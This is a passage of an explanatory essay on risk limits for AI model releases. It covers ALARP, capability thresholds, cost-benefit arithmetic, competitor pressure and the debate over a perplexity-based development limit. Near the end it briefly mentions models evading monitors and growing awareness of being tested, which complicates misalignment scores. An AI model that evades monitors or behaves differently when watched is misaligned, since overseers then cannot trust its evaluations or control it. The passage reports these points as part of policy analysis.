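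Between the two British limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Touzet and colleagues explain that this means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. This combines a threshold with a weighing of costs and would suit AI releases well. A developer might refuse any release with a risk above 1%, accept any below 0.01%, and have to justify those in between. General release, at 0.6%, falls in the middle band. Restricting the model would give up $20 million of benefit to prevent $27 million of expected harm, so the developer would have to restrict it.

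These figures don't transfer to AI. The nuclear limit is on deaths and the aviation limit is on failures per flight hour, while the example event is defined by dollars lost over a year. No one could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying a plane and waiting, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers can calculate that rate from the failure rates of parts they understand, but AI developers have no equivalent set of well-understood parts.

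Even these industries don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines all use fixed requirements too. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover from flooding. Certification requires evidence from observation, measurement or testing, and the programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them.

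Touzet and colleagues want both kinds of rule for AI, and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They concede that nobody can currently prove a zero probability for an AI model, because developers don't design its inner workings part by part. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out every frontier model that poses any risk of such harm.

Proposals for AI have mostly not specified numerical risk limits. Koessler and colleagues suggest a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They think regulators have the best claim to set the figures. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a tolerance set beforehand. At a summit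 in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define it by capabilities instead of risk. In their 2026 workshop report, Jackson and colleagues still found thresholds that used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are too vague to enforce consistently.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers prefer such thresholds mainly because they can test for an ability before release, whereas estimating harm also requires figures for attackers, defences and damage. A capability threshold also lets a company avoid announcing how many deaths or how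 much financial loss it is willing to risk, which may be part of the appeal.

Capability thresholds also create bad incentives. Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's older policy, reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

Nobody can explain why a capability threshold is set at a particular level without connecting it to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a risk threshold, using a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed it, and then relying mainly on the resulting capability threshold for decisions. They want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without mechanically determining it, because risk estimates are still so unreliable.

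The simple chain shows how this could work with a limit of 0.5% for the example event. It had 20 serious attempts, and 2% of successful attacks were large enough to count. The probability of the event is then roughly

20 × share past the safeguards × share of those that succeed × 0.02

| Share of unblocked attacks that succeed | Largest share that can get past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.25% | 100% |
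| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 5% |

The capability threshold is a success rate of 1.25%. Below that, the developer meets the limit without safeguards. The example model's success rate is 5%, so its safeguards must stop three quarters of attempts, but they now stop only 70%. The developer would still need to find out which test score corresponds to a 1.25% success rate, and the workshop on hacking puzzles showed how widely experts differ on that kind of question. But if the estimate of 20 attempts later proved to be 40, anyone could see that the threshold had to change.

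Some laws start from an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Koessler and colleagues accept this measure as a first filter because developers know it early, but they do not accept it as a basis for deciding what is safe.

### Who gains and who pays

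The break-even formula adds up benefits and losses without asking whose they are. The developer and its customers would get most of the $20 million, while the $5 billion could fall on hospitals or firms that never used the model. If the developer kept $15 million of the benefit and expected to pay 2% of the losses through lawsuits, its own break-even would be

$15 million / (0.02 × $5 billion) = 15 percentage points

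That is nearly 40 times the break-even for society as a whole. A developer that counted only its own profits and losses would release almost any model.

Making the company pay for more of the harm would narrow the gap, but it can't pay more than it has. Distributing the harm more fairly may also require separate limits. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities face stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. A release rule could set a stricter limit for attacks on hospitals than for attacks on banks, even if the attacks on hospitals cost less.

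### Competitors as a reason to proceed

A rival's similar model lowers the marginal risk of a release, but it also lowers the added benefit, because customers could use the rival's model instead. Suppose that, with the rival's model available, general release adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $10 million of expected harm. If the added benefit also falls, from $20 million to $5 million, restriction is still the better choice. A developer that counts only the rival's effect on harm would compare $10 million with $20 million and choose general release. Its revenue might well be $20 million, but revenue taken from a competitor is mostly not a gain to society.

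Anthropic argues that keeping up with its competitors helps less directly, by allowing it to do safety research and influence the industry. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. If even one serious competitor is careless, Anthropic may not be bound by either promise.

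Williams and Freund think that dropping the older commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the new policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old commitment had an escape clause that would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

How much of its lead a developer loses by delaying a release depends on who else waits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June 2026 probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow the American lead. If all American companies held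 their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. That weakens China as a reason for American developers to hurry, but a company that waits alone could still lose ground to an American rival that releases on schedule.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that the risks were low and that continuing kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as choosing especially useful applications, making safer practices practical for others and informing the world about AI. The conclusion includes no figure for the harm or the benefit. Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement to the chief executive and the Responsible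 Scaling Officer, except when marginal risk plays a major part.

A release can pass such a test without being the best option. In the example, general release passes because it brings $100 million of benefit and $30 million of expected harm, but it is $7 million worse than release to vetted users. Anthropic's test covers the company's activities as a whole, and a company can be good for the world while releasing a particular model too early or too widely. A useful test would compare each release with the best alternative, including a later release.

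Critics also dispute the benefit. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build powerful AI, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are still badly inadequate. The blogger adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. These objections show that Anthropic's effect on its competitors, one of the largest supposed benefits, could be a harm, though they don't show that the harms outweigh the benefits overall.

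### A limit without a probability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on AI development that uses no estimate of harm. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described the proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until people had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

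Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one, the model gives a probability to every possible next token:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the logarithmic score from the section on calibration, applied to text instead of events, so lower is better. It describes a model after pretraining, the stage when it learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 40%. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe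 da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit, and suggest that the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. They also say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki gives one example, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

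Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with abilities scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

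| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pachocki conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed using it with other measurements. The omission is large enough that a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat, since some changes to training make the loss worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Anthropic's reply also said that companies could spend the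 waiting time finding better ways to train models (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

A pretraining limit could even block the better-behaved model. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower for misalignment on automated tests, with Fable 5.2 at 2.67 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 at 3.19. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this result.

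Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's abilities after all training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also favours outside auditors based at the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These measurements would be better warning signs than loss alone, but they don't give a probability of harm either.

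That isn't a decisive objection, since SUBSAFE manages without one. But SUBSAFE's inspectors test things like hull strength, which directly affects whether a submarine floods, while perplexity is much less directly related to harm. Different developers also measure perplexity on different data, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even the way a model splits text into tokens affects the score. An agreed limit could still gain time, and companies could apply it before anyone has a trustworthy estimate of harm. It wouldn't help the developer in the example choose between general release and release to vetted users, because the model has the same perplexity under both.
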